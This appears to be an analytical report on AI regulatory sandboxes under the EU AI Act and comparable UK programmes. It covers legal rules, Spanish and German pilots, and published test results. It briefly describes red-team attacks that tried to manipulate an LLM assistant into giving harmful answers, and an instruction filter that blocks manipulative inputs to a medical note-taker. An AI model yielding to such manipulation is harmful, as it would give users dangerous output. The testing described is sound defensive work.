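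The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, formally commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. It referred to two earlier joint opinions with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities (EDPS, 2026). In the more recent opinion, on the Digital Omnibus, the two bodies asked for data protection authorities to take part in supervising EU-level sandboxes. The draft's recitals mentioned "a competent data protection authority", but the final ones use the plural. The plural fits a project with hospitals in two countries, where two authorities may be responsible.

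The authority does not need its own laboratory. The final recitals encourage it to offer digital, physical or hybrid test facilities, or to refer participants to them. They also list TEFs among the organisations to involve where appropriate. The X-ray company could run its scanner tests at a TEF-Health site under the authority's supervision. People with the right equipment would take the measurements, and the authority could check that they followed the plan.

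A notified body can also take part, to learn about the tests and methods before it has to assess the tool. But it must remain independent, because if it helped the company redesign the tool, it would later have to judge its own advice. A sensible division is for the notified body to comment on what evidence it will need and leave design decisions to the company.

### Supervision during the project

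The authority keeps secure records of the project and, under the draft, can ask for more information needed for supervision. The plan also sets out a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks justify one. Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

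This definition leaves out near misses. Suppose that in the third week the tool fails to flag two collapsed lungs in patients lying down, and the radiologist finds both in time. Nobody is harmed, so these are not serious incidents. If the plan covers only serious incidents, the authority may not hear about the two cases until the project ends. The company should therefore agree to report every collapsed lung the tool misses during the live trial.

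Article 57 requires adequate mitigation of significant risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. While looking for the cause, the company in this example could restrict the tool to patients who are standing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the company's participation. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act. The draft also allowed a suspension if the company broke the conditions of the plan or gave good reasons for wanting to stop.

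The authority can stop a trial, but Article 57 also requires it to use its discretion to support innovation. Staff who have spent months helping a company may hesitate to stop its trial. The plan can make stopping easier by naming events that end the trial automatically, such as a third missed collapse among patients lying down.

If the project needs more time, the two sides can agree on an extension. The draft required them to agree at least 30 days before the planned end, which would be 3 May 2028 for the X-ray tool.

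### Written proof and exit report

The company can leave with two documents, a written proof and an exit report. The written proof, which the company has to request, briefly records the activities it completed successfully. Under the draft, the proof also records which legal requirements the authority examined and whether the company completed the project. The exit report includes the same information, plus the main legal questions, how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases.

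An exit report must cover the "related results" of the activities, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, but the draft's list of contents did not mention measurements. An authority could therefore describe the emergency department trial at length without stating how many collapsed lungs the tool missed, and such a report would be of little use to a notified body. In the plan, the company should ask for an annex that gives the four basic counts for each scenario, the software version, the cut-off and the reasons for discarding any cases.

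The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the exit report, which can create a timing problem. If the company applies on 2 August 2027, the deadline for states to open their sandboxes, it may not get a decision until 2 November. If agreeing on the plan then takes a month and the project takes six, the exit report could arrive on 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices. The notified body's assessment would still have to follow. The provider of a power-grid controller, which falls under Annex III, would have only a month between the authority's decision and the day the high-risk rules start to apply to its system. Both companies could still use the sandbox after those dates, but they would have to delay their launch or launch without the exit report.

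The full exit report can be published only if the company agrees. Under the draft, the authority could publish key findings without the company's agreement, as long as they contained nothing confidential. Companies with poor results have little reason to agree, so the published reports will probably make sandbox projects as a whole look better than they are.

Article 57 allows a provider to use the documents in its conformity assessment but does not require it to show a critical report to its notified body. A notified body that knows a product has been through a sandbox should therefore ask for the exit report. Under the draft, market surveillance authorities could also request information from the authority that supervised the project.

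### What taking part changes in law

Authorities may not impose administrative fines on a participant for infringing the AI Act if it observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them were actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance.

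For the X-ray company, protection from fines under data protection law is probably worth more than protection under the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin when the product goes on the market, so the company can break few of them during the project. If it did break one, the maximum fine for most infringements would be €150,000, because the limit for an SME is the lower of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, and the company has €5 million in sales. Data protection law applies as soon as the company handles an identifiable patient's X-ray, and its maximum fine for the most serious infringements is the higher of €20 million and 4% of turnover, which here is €20 million. A real fine would have to be proportionate and would probably be far lower, but the company still has good reason to make sure the data protection authority gives guidance rather than just receiving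 a copy of the plan.

Authorities can order changes or end a trial even if the company is protected from fines. Article 57 does not specify whether that protection continues after launch if the company keeps following the guidance, so the company should assume it ends at launch.

The company remains liable under EU and national law for damage that its experiments cause to others. If a patient in the trial receives treatment too late because the tool failed to flag a collapsed lung, the patient can claim compensation. The authority does not take on this liability by agreeing to the plan. The company should check before the trial that its insurance covers an unfinished product.

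After completing a sandbox project, the provider still has to show that its system meets every requirement. The project does not give the system the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, under which an authority has to accept that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence against it. Neither taking part in a sandbox nor leaving it successfully counts as permission to sell the system.

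Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the exit report and written proof "positively into account", with a view to speeding up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The Act does not define "reasonable extent". A notified body could reasonably accept the scanner tests without repeating them if it agreed with the method and the company had not changed the software since, but it could not waive the robustness requirement. If the report showed that the tool often missed collapses in patients lying down, the word "positively" would hardly oblige the notified body to overlook the problem.

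The exit report is less useful for the grid controller, which does not go through an outside assessment that the report could shorten. The report may help if a market surveillance authority later questions the product, and an electricity company could ask to see it before buying.

The limited legal reward may discourage companies from applying. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists attractiveness to providers, capacity and coordination as the three main challenges for sandboxes. A presumption of conformity would attract more companies, but it would also turn the authority's advisers into certifiers. The presumption would be hard to justify if a project examined only two or three requirements, or if the company changed the software after the tests. The present rule seems safer, provided that notified bodies avoid repeating sound tests in practice.

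### Legal guidance or technical testing

A sandbox project can consist mainly of legal guidance, or it can include structured technical testing. EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that helps prepare sandboxes, calls the version with structured testing a digital sandbox. The Commission's rules cover both. The draft of those rules required the written proof to list development, training, validation and testing only "as applicable", so a company could complete a project without running any tests.

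Legal guidance is cheaper and quicker, and an authority can provide it without a laboratory, so it can help more companies. It can also answer many questions that no experiment would. For example, the X-ray company may not know whether a hospital that retrains the tool on its own images becomes the provider, or how the AI Act's documentation fits with the file it already keeps under medical-device law. A wrong answer to such a question could make later tests useless, for instance if the company tested the tool for a purpose that it then had to change.

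But some legal questions depend on facts that only a test can establish. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Lawyers can confirm that the doctor is able to overrule the X-ray tool, but if doctors find only half of the collapses the tool misses, that oversight may not be effective. Accuracy and robustness also have to be tested. An authority that has read only the company's documents can explain what evidence the law requires, but it has little basis for judging whether the tool works.

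Technical testing has drawbacks besides its cost. It can take months and requires data, equipment and staff that many authorities lack. An authority that helped design a test may also find it harder to criticise the product later. A hospital could easily mistake a good result from a public programme for a certificate.

For systems that could injure people, it is probably best to settle the legal questions first and then have a TEF or another independent laboratory do the technical testing. A company that only needs to know whether its product is high-risk can stop after the legal part. The written proof should state which kind of project the company completed, because a buyer might otherwise assume that an authority had observed the system in operation.

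### The optional EU-level sandbox

The July 2026 amendment allows but does not require the AI Office to set up its own sandbox. The sandbox would cover only the two groups of systems that the AI Office supervises itself. Systems in the first group are built on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, and were developed by the same company or corporate group as the model. Systems in the second group are, or are part of, the very large online platforms and search engines designated under EU law.

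The first group excludes AI systems related to the products listed in Annex I, systems for critical infrastructure, and certain systems used in law enforcement, border control, finance and the courts. The X-ray tool and the grid controller would therefore have to use a national sandbox even if their makers had trained their own language models. A recruitment assistant could qualify only if its maker or another company in the same corporate group had developed the underlying model.

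SMEs and small mid-caps (companies that have recently outgrown the SME definition) would have priority. But few companies of that size train general-purpose models or run very large platforms, so the priority may make little difference. The AI Office would have to work closely with other authorities, particularly where a project also fell under other laws, such as data protection law. The EDPS may set up a separate sandbox for the EU institutions' own AI systems.

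### The Council's recommendation on sandboxes in general

Sandboxes under the AI Act are only one kind of regulatory sandbox. On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes for all kinds of innovative products, alongside a proposed European Innovation Act. According to *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026), the Council announced on 4 December that the member states had agreed on the recommendation's common principles. The recommendation sets out minimum elements for a shared European framework and asks member states to keep paperwork low for companies and authorities.

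The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act or the implementing regulation. But it covers sandboxes that can grant temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which the AI Act's sandboxes do not. A company developing a delivery robot for hospital grounds and nearby streets might use an AI sandbox to examine the robot's software and a transport sandbox to obtain an exemption from a traffic rule that assumes every vehicle has a driver. The implementing regulation allows such parallel projects.

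Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes the Commission's proposal as both administrative coordination and a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Experience with exemptions could help legislators find rules that serve little purpose, but a few trouble-free months would be weak evidence for abolishing a safety rule.

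## What sandboxes in the EU have shown so far

By December 2026, Spain was the only EU country known to have taken a group of high-risk AI systems through a regulatory sandbox from selection to completion. Germany had simulated a sandbox with two start-ups, and the EU-funded EUSAIR project had run pilots with companies. These projects produced much legal and procedural guidance but very little public evidence about how AI systems behave under stress.

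### How many are running

Ahern's August 2025 survey, as summarised by Marcelin, found that Spain had a working sandbox, five states were building one, four said they intended to, and 16 had not announced plans. These figures add up to 26, so one of the 27 member states is missing. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* still counts only one working sandbox in May 2026, when the EU institutions provisionally agreed to give states another year.

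That sandbox was almost certainly Spain's, which closed on 12 June 2026. Spain's supervisory agency, AESIA, has announced new calls for applicants. Unless one of these calls has opened, or another country has started a sandbox without attracting much notice, the EU has gone from one working sandbox for high-risk AI to none.

Some counts are higher because they use a looser definition. Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) lists Denmark's sandbox as operational. Denmark's data protection authority and Agency for Digital Government run it together. They focus on data protection law and plan to add the AI Act. France's data protection authority has run a similar programme. Such sandboxes can help a company find out whether it may train a model on patient records, but they do not show whether a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements.

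Spain's government created its sandbox as a pilot by Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft. A ministry ran it, whereas the Act requires a competent authority to set up the sandbox.

Germany is among the countries preparing a permanent sandbox. Pappelbaum (2026) reports in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* that the country's upper house approved the national law on AI supervision in July 2026. The law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator, which plans to run the sandbox.

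### Spain's twelve systems

Spain limited its first call to 12 high-risk systems, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). By the deadline of 30 January 2025, 44 applications had arrived. Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) names the provisional selection, which the ministry made with an eye to variety:

| Area | Systems |
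|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions; transcription of calls to Galicia's emergency centre |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines; face recognition in crowds |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs; matching of freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents in transport; cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution |
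| Machinery | An assistant at Airbus that answers operators' questions about work instructions |
| Medical devices | A platform for sleep problems that uses wearable sensors; a voice assistant that phones patients to monitor them |
| In vitro diagnostics | Assessment of the risk of metabolic diseases such as diabetes from clinical and genetic data |

Up to 18 SMEs and six start-ups were to take part, including one French organisation. The ministry's closing announcement uses the same two figures to describe the 44 applications, which is probably a mistake.

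Choosing varied products made sense for a programme meant to produce general guidance, but it also means that each result comes from one or two products. If the face recognition system had done badly in poor light, for instance, nobody could have concluded much about other face recognition systems.

The work began in April 2025 and had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the Act. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) reports that 11 systems completed the programme. It does not explain what happened to the twelfth, although the terms allowed participants to withdraw.

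The compliance check seems to have been done largely on paper. In the manual for the sandbox's checklists, AESIA (2025) describes the programme as a "theoretical" test environment that centred on training and advice and included a simulated conformity assessment. AESIA's description mentions no threat scenarios, test sites or stress tests. Some participants may have tested their products anyway, but the ministry has not reported any measurements.

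Error counts are missing for the emergency-call system, for example. A transcription error in a street name could send an ambulance to the wrong place, and errors are more likely when the caller is shouting beside a motorway or switching between Galician and Spanish. A stress test could play recorded calls with increasing traffic noise and count the wrong addresses at each level. A simulated conformity assessment could establish that the provider had a procedure for such a test, but an emergency centre thinking of buying the system would want the error counts.

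### What the checklists measure

According to AESIA, each company filled in 12 spreadsheets during the diagnostic work, one for each of these requirements: quality management, risk management, human oversight, data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, logging, technical documentation, monitoring after launch, and serious incidents. Each spreadsheet lists recommended measures and links them to the relevant paragraphs of the Act.

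For every measure, the company rated the expected difficulty as high, medium or low and chose one of eight levels of maturity. The spreadsheet then filled in the next step automatically. The eight levels lead to five outcomes:

| State of the measure | Next step |
|---|---|
| Not in place, and not fully documented | Document and implement it |
| Documented, but not fully in place | Implement it |
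| In place, but not fully documented | Document it |
| Documented and in place | None |
| Unnecessary for this system | None |

The company added deadlines and estimates of effort, and the result became its adaptation plan. If the transcription software already recorded every correction an operator made, but nobody had written down how, the spreadsheet would list documenting the practice as a task. This is a practical way for a small company facing 12 sets of requirements to turn the law into a list of tasks.

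But the scale does not rate how well a measure works. A provider that had set up and documented a good procedure for measuring transcription errors could mark it complete even if the procedure showed that the software got one address in ten wrong. The company also assigned the ratings itself. AESIA reports that the checklists passed their test in the sandbox but does not explain what would have counted as failure.

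Comparing each company's ratings with an independent assessor's would be a useful check. If companies considered 80 of 100 measures complete and the assessor accepted only 60, other providers would know how much to distrust their own self-assessments. Spain's simulated conformity assessments may well have produced the data for this, and the ministry could publish the totals without naming anyone.

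Participants could also propose their own measures. The ministry's department for digitalisation and AI, SEDIA, judged whether each proposal would satisfy the Act, consulting outside experts if necessary. This let companies correct the guidance when they had found a better solution, but AESIA does not report how many proposals SEDIA accepted.

### The sixteen guides

The main public product of the Spanish sandbox is a set of 16 guides. The minister, Óscar López, announced their publication on 11 December 2025. The first guide is a general introduction to the Act. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), guides 3 to 15 cover specific legal and technical requirements, and guide 16 is the checklist manual.

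AESIA expects the guides to be more detailed than the coming European standards, because the standards will mostly set out what a provider has to achieve, while the guides suggest how. The guides are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of conformity. They also came out before the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. AESIA (2025) planned to update them once it passed, so a provider should check the date on its copy. The amendment matters for products like the Airbus assistant because machinery now falls under Section B of Annex I.

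It is hard to tell how much of the advice rests on experience with the 12 systems. AESIA (2025) presents the guides as the result of the sandbox's work and learning. But the measures came from good practice in the software industry, according to the checklist manual, and one of the sandbox's stated aims was to find out whether the guides could be applied. So participants probably tried out existing drafts. That is a reasonable way to improve a guide, but it would help to know which recommendations changed and why, especially if several companies had tried a measure and found it unworkable.

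In its terms, SEDIA promised an evaluation report to every participant that finished and a public report on the sandbox's overall results. The ministry's closing announcement directs readers to the guides but does not mention the public report. It quotes the Secretary of State at length but no participants, and gives no figures for participants' costs, satisfaction or time spent. SEDIA also promised to keep the information that companies supplied permanently confidential, which will make it difficult to supply the missing evidence later.

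### An attack test in the EUSAIR pilots

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, EUSAIR's pilots began in October 2025, with an end date of June 2026, and could take up to 90 use cases. The number of completed pilots may be much lower. The European Commission describes the pilots as a place where providers and regulators could test real cases against the AI Act.

Buscemi and colleagues describe one of these sandboxes. An Italian start-up had built an assistant that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments. EU data protection law requires these assessments before an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk, such as monitoring a public square with cameras. The assistant, which runs on a large language model, asks the user questions in English, French or Italian and drafts the assessment from the answers.

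The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, acting as outside tester, used StrongReject, a public benchmark that checks whether a language model can be manipulated into giving harmful answers. A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded, according to Buscemi and colleagues. The start-up's developer and product manager added safeguards, and the assistant resisted attacks better in a later run. Legal experts from EUSAIR then interpreted the remaining risk, and the test report became an appendix to the exit report.

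An outsider found a weakness and the company reduced it before launch, which is what sandboxes are supposed to make possible. But Buscemi and colleagues do not give the number of attempted attacks or the success rate before or after the repair. Their description would fit, for example, a fall from 60 successes to 30 on a benchmark of 300 attacks, which would be strong evidence that the safeguards helped. It would also fit a fall from 12 to 8, which could easily be luck because a language model does not always answer the same prompt in the same way.

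Even a large fall would be weak evidence that the system can resist new attacks, because the testers used the same benchmark before and after the repair. Safeguards can stop known attacks and still fail against adaptive ones, as with the web agents described earlier.

The testers also compared how well the assistant completed assessments with different language models and in different languages. This is probably the more important test for a customer, because an assessment in Italian that leaves out a serious risk is a more likely problem than a user trying to extract harmful instructions. Buscemi and colleagues do not report the results of this comparison, or whether the assistant still did its normal job as well after the repair. Safeguards against harmful requests can make a model refuse legitimate ones, such as when a clinic describes how it stores records of drug addiction.

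The pilot used only part of the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator. The shared data format, dashboard and report generator worked without changes. The testers did not use the questionnaire, test engine or complete log, and instead ran the tests elsewhere and imported the results.

Without the log, a reader of the exit report has to trust that nobody altered or omitted a result after the test. There is no sign that anyone did. But the institute developed the software, ran the tests and wrote up the pilot, so an independent record would have been valuable.

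The institutional setting was also partly artificial because the EUSAIR consortium played the role of the competent authority, so its exit report probably lacks the legal weight of one from a real authority. The assistant is probably not a high-risk system, since the uses listed in the Act do not include helping with data protection paperwork. The pilot is therefore better evidence of whether a sandbox can organise a technical test than of how to test a surgical robot or a grid controller.

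One observation that does apply more widely is that technical, legal and subject experts drew different conclusions from the same results. Agreeing on a pass mark beforehand would not have removed every disagreement, but it would have stopped them from seeing the repaired assistant's score first and then arguing about whether the assistant was good enough.

### Germany's simulation without test data

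In May 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), the Bundesnetzagentur and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse began a seven-month project to simulate an AI Act sandbox. Two companies developing medical devices took part for about five months. The main limitation was that no technical testing took place. According to the final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (Bundesnetzagentur, BfDI and Hessian Ministry for Digitalisation and Innovation, 2026), this was because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data that it could lawfully use.

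Access to data is likely to be an obstacle again, particularly in medicine. Start-ups need patient data to test their products, but hospitals are reluctant to share data with a start-up whose product is untested. The Act's special rule on reusing personal data in a sandbox, which did not yet apply in 2025, should help future participants, but it does not oblige hospitals to share data. The German authorities recommend checking whether suitable data exist before admitting a project.

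They also want participants to arrive with documentation and software that testers can examine, but while the company can still change the product. An X-ray company that applies with only an idea has nothing to test, while one that has finished its tool may find the authority's advice too expensive to follow. The authorities suggest that a company could use the sandbox first for a legal feasibility study and again for a technical check shortly before launch. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin summarises, similarly argue that systems in early and late development need different support.

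The project produced legal guidance. The central problem in both cases was the overlap between the AI Act, medical-device law and data protection law. Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) describes a roadmap showing how the AI Act and medical-device law fit together while a company develops a device with high-risk AI. A start-up that follows two separate lists of requirements may document the same risk twice or, worse, wrongly assume that one file covers both laws.

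The Bundesnetzagentur also expects exit reports to speed up conformity assessment, perhaps significantly. The simulation could not test this because the products were far too early in development for a notified body to assess.

The companies had hoped for more help than the authorities could give. In a sandbox, the authorities can explain what the law requires but do not act as the company's lawyer, and they advise making this clear at the start. They would admit only projects with a legal question that matters to other companies and that an ordinary consultation with a lawyer would not settle. Participants were also very concerned about confidentiality.

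The project did not resolve how a sandbox should handle advice that draws on another company's confidential files. Suppose an authority learns from one company's files how to make a warning about poor X-rays more effective. Passing the idea on to the next applicant would give away the first company's work, but keeping silent would withhold advice that could make the second product safer.

### The evidence, sorted

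The three programmes taught different things, and the published evidence for each is uneven:

| Subject | Main findings | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the law | Where the AI Act overlaps with medical-device and data protection law; which questions suit a sandbox | A German final report and roadmap, based on two companies |
| Documentation | How to break 12 requirements down into measures and plan the missing ones | Spain's 16 guides; no figures on how well they worked for the 11 systems that finished |
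| Behaviour under stress | One assistant resisted attacks better after a repair | A short account by Buscemi and colleagues, without failure rates |

The first two rows are useful to a provider today. The roadmap and guides can save a small company weeks of legal work, and they do not need a large sample to be useful, because an explanation of how two laws overlap can be correct even if it comes from a single case. Failure rates are harder to generalise, and the projects have not published any.

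Some of the imbalance comes from the rules on publication. Under Article 57 of the Act, as reproduced by Prighter, an exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, and the authority may not want to publicize a project that went badly.

Removing the names would not always hide a participant's identity, because anyone who read that a Spanish system for transcribing emergency calls had failed a noise test would know which one it was. An authority with only 11 or 12 participants could instead publish totals for each requirement, such as how many systems missed their accuracy target at first and how many met it after changes. It could also delay publication until the company had repaired the fault. The German authorities recommend a publishable summary with every exit report, so someone would at least have to decide what the public can learn from each project.

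CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note that EUSAIR supported, collects the views of researchers, officials and practitioners. One contributor objects to calling sandboxes laboratories because they usually have no research question, hypothesis or method that would make the results reproducible. Others want sandboxes to record failures as well as successes. These views are compatible, since an authority can record that a face recognition system failed in poor light without running a scientific experiment, though it does need to note how many images the testers used and how dark they were.

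### Do authorities have the capacity?

Ahern identifies capacity as a considerable challenge for member states, and the German project supports this concern. Three public bodies ran it with support from the Hessian justice ministry, an AI research centre, an innovation laboratory, a testing hub and a university network, yet it covered only two companies and included no technical tests. Much of the effort went into working out how a sandbox should operate, so a second round should take less effort. If that round included tests, however, it would need engineers and data that the first did not.

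The German government's bill on AI supervision, as printed by the Bundestag, puts the Bundesnetzagentur's yearly costs at about €3.7 million for staff, €1.1 million for other direct expenses and €1.4 million for overheads. The €6.2 million total covers all the agency's new duties under the law, not just the sandbox. At an assumed €90,000 a post, the staff budget would pay for about 41 people, and smaller countries will have fewer.

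Spain's sandbox handled 12 systems in 14 months. If all 27 member states matched that rate, they could handle about 280 systems a year. That would still be only a small part of the market if high-risk AI becomes as common as the AI Act's long list of uses suggests.

Supporters can reply that a sandbox does not have to work with every company directly. Spain's guides are available to providers that never applied, and answering one well-chosen legal question can resolve it for a whole sector. Authorities can also leave measurements to TEFs or other laboratories, as EUSAIR did with the institute in Luxembourg. This argument works well for legal guidance but less well for testing, because a good explanation of human oversight helps every maker of X-ray software, while a test of one company's tool provides very little evidence about a competitor's.

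### Divergent practice and the search for a mild sandbox

The sandbox programmes so far have differed so much that participation alone indicates little about what a company did. The Spanish companies went through a simulated conformity assessment, the German ones received recommendations and a roadmap, and the Italian start-up got an exit report with attack tests attached. A notified body would have to read all three sets of documents closely to learn whether anyone had tried to make the product fail.

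These gaps may widen because countries are relying on different kinds of institutions. The Future of Life Institute found that data protection authorities lead the preparations in some countries and new AI agencies in others. Practice could also differ within a country. The AI bill that Spain's government approved in May 2026 would let market surveillance authorities and the authorities responsible for notified bodies open their own sandboxes for the sectors they supervise. A medical regulator would probably know more about X-ray tools than a general AI agency, but two regulators could interpret the same article of the Act differently.

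The common rules and templates that the Commission adopted in November 2026 should make the paperwork more uniform. The German authorities warn against making the procedure itself too rigid, because companies take part voluntarily and their cases differ. These aims are compatible, because an authority can adapt the tests to the product and still report the number of cases and failures in a standard form.

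Templates will not settle what the Act's vaguer terms mean. For example, the Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative. One authority might accept X-rays from three hospitals while another asked for ten, even if both filled in the same form correctly. Spain's guides bind neither Spanish companies nor German officials. The Council's recommendation of December 2026 encourages agreements on cross-border projects and joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes, according to The Brussels Times. But Europalov describes the proposal behind it as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, so the recommendation's effect on AI Act sandboxes may be small.

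Ahern warns that such differences could encourage "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose sandbox suits them best. There is no evidence of this so far, and there could hardly be any, because companies cannot choose between sandboxes when only one is open. The French participant in Spain's sandbox shows that companies will cross a border to join, but it may have done so because France had nothing comparable.

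The temptation to seek a lenient sandbox should also vary with the product. A maker of surgical robots gains little from one, since a notified body will still examine the evidence and can ask for more. The provider of a grid controller assesses its own product, so a favourable exit report might be the only outside opinion a customer sees. If arbitrage appears, it will probably start with systems that providers assess themselves. Some participants in the CybeRights workshop favoured a single national AI office to guard against this. That would stop companies from choosing between authorities within a country, but they could still choose between countries.

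### Are there good enough reasons to join?

Because participation is voluntary, a sandbox can fail by attracting too few companies. Spain's sandbox received almost four applications for each place when the high-risk rules were still more than a year away, and 11 of the 12 selected systems finished. This is the best available evidence that providers have reason to join.

Spain's sandbox received 44 applications for 12 places, but this does not show that companies would fill sandboxes in 27 countries. The Spanish participants received free training, expert advice and the publicity of being first in Europe. Companies also applied when they expected the rules to take effect in August 2026, and the postponement has since made preparing for them less urgent.

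The German companies mainly wanted guidance on the law, so a sandbox that offers only technical tests may struggle to attract start-ups. If a sandbox offers only guidance, it may fill its places without giving the public evidence that the products are safe. A combined programme could attract companies with legal advice and require them to take a basic technical test. Authorities would have to keep that test affordable, or they would lose the small companies that the sandboxes are meant to help.

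The Regulatory Review also reports the objection that small firms may lack the legal expertise to apply and to cope with supervision, even when the sandbox is free. Spain's figures are somewhat reassuring, since most of the expected participants were SMEs or start-ups. However, the ministry has not published how many small firms gave up before applying, and probably does not have that figure.

The second is that participants remain liable for damage to third parties, though this gives companies little reason to avoid sandboxes in particular, since they would also be liable if they tested outside one. The time involved may be a greater deterrent. Spain's programme lasted 14 months, and the participants that finished it still have to complete a real conformity assessment.

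## What comparable programmes outside the EU have shown

The UK's AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI, has published how many errors products made and in how many cases, which the EU's sandboxes mostly have not done. A pilot in Singapore is more useful for learning how professional testers work. Programmes in Norway and in British finance add a few points about testing, and economists have measured how a financial sandbox affected the companies in it.

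### Eleven products in the AI Airlock

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), started its AI Airlock sandbox in spring 2024. Companies that take part still need the usual approval afterwards. Citeline's *Pilot Phase For UK MHRA’s AI Airlock To Get Underway Post-Summer* describes the Airlock as "not a route to market".

The MHRA's AI Airlock pilot attracted 40 applications (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). The agency chose five products, and four finished. The fifth, Lenus Stratify, withdrew (MHRA, *Exploring AI in healthcare*, 2025). The second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, attracted 51 applications and included seven products (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

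Each company worked with the MHRA to turn a question about the rules into a test plan. It could then use up to three settings. What the Airlock calls a simulation is a workshop in which experts discuss the product. In virtual tests, the company runs its software on stored or artificial data. In real-world tests, the software runs alongside clinicians, but nobody uses the test outputs to treat patients. All four pilot products went beyond workshops, but only three of the seven in the second phase did:

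| Product | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Impression (Philips) | Summarises radiology reports | Radiologists agreed with an AI judge's scores 65–84% of the time |
| SmartGuideline | Answers questions from clinical guidelines | No invented answers in 436, against 23 for ChatGPT-4o |
| OncoFlow | Extracts breast cancer data and finds matching treatments | Up to 90% accuracy in extracting data |
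| FAMOS | Monitors other companies' AI in hospitals | Doctors' agreement with the AI rose at one of two hospitals |
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | Two safeguards cut the share of notes with risky content from 39% to 20% |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital notes | Monitoring missed a simulated new disease |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses images of tissue | An update improved performance without changing the intended purpose |

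The companies ran these tests themselves. The MHRA advised on methods, but in the pilot it saw neither the test data nor the products' technical files. In the second phase the companies also did all the analysis, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The agency considers this appropriate because the Airlock exists to find gaps in the rules, not to assess products. A hospital should therefore treat the figures as a company's own results, obtained with a regulator's advice.

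### Invented answers and unwanted content

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline searches national guidelines and bases its answers on the passages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The company compared it with ChatGPT-4o in tests with doctors who did not know which system they were using. In the main test, SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in 436 answers, while ChatGPT-4o produced 23 in 436 (5.3%).

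The MHRA's published counts show no hallucinations in 436 answers, which puts the 95% upper limit on the hallucination rate at about 0.7%. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day could therefore still produce up to about seven hallucinations daily. The questions came from national guidance, so the result is weaker evidence about questions that the guidelines do not cover.

An earlier version avoided hallucinations partly by not answering. It left 35 of 413 questions unanswered even though it had the information to answer those 35. The later version failed to answer only five of 436, but small changes in wording still affected whether it answered. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

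AutoMedica's risk rating is less convincing than its counts. It rated the severity of hallucinations as 3 for ChatGPT but only 1 for SmartGuideline, because it found none in SmartGuideline's answers. But a hallucinated wrong dose is equally dangerous from either system. AutoMedica then multiplied each system's highest likelihood by its highest severity, which gave ChatGPT a score of 9 and SmartGuideline a score of 2. With equal severity, SmartGuideline would have scored 6. The method is also crude because it can multiply the likelihood of one kind of error by the severity of another.

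The MHRA concluded that guidance should encourage retrieval-augmented generation. It also wants guidance to emphasise monitoring after release, because tests before launch may miss rare hallucinations.

TORTUS raised a different problem. It is a Class I device, the lowest risk class in the UK, because its purpose is only to document consultations. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, it may influence treatment. Its maker, TORTUS AI, tested two safeguards. A fact checker removes statements that the transcript does not support, and an instruction filter blocks requests outside the product's purpose, such as asking for a likely diagnosis. The MHRA published the share of notes with unsupported content that could affect care:

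| Safeguards in use | Virtual tests | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Fact checker only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The fact checker worked in both settings. The filter helped in the virtual tests, but TORTUS AI found no statistically significant effect in real consultations. The testers added an instruction to every virtual consultation, and many of these instructions were meant to mislead the system. In real consultations, only 15% of users typed anything into the box that the filter checks, and they rarely tried to manipulate the system.

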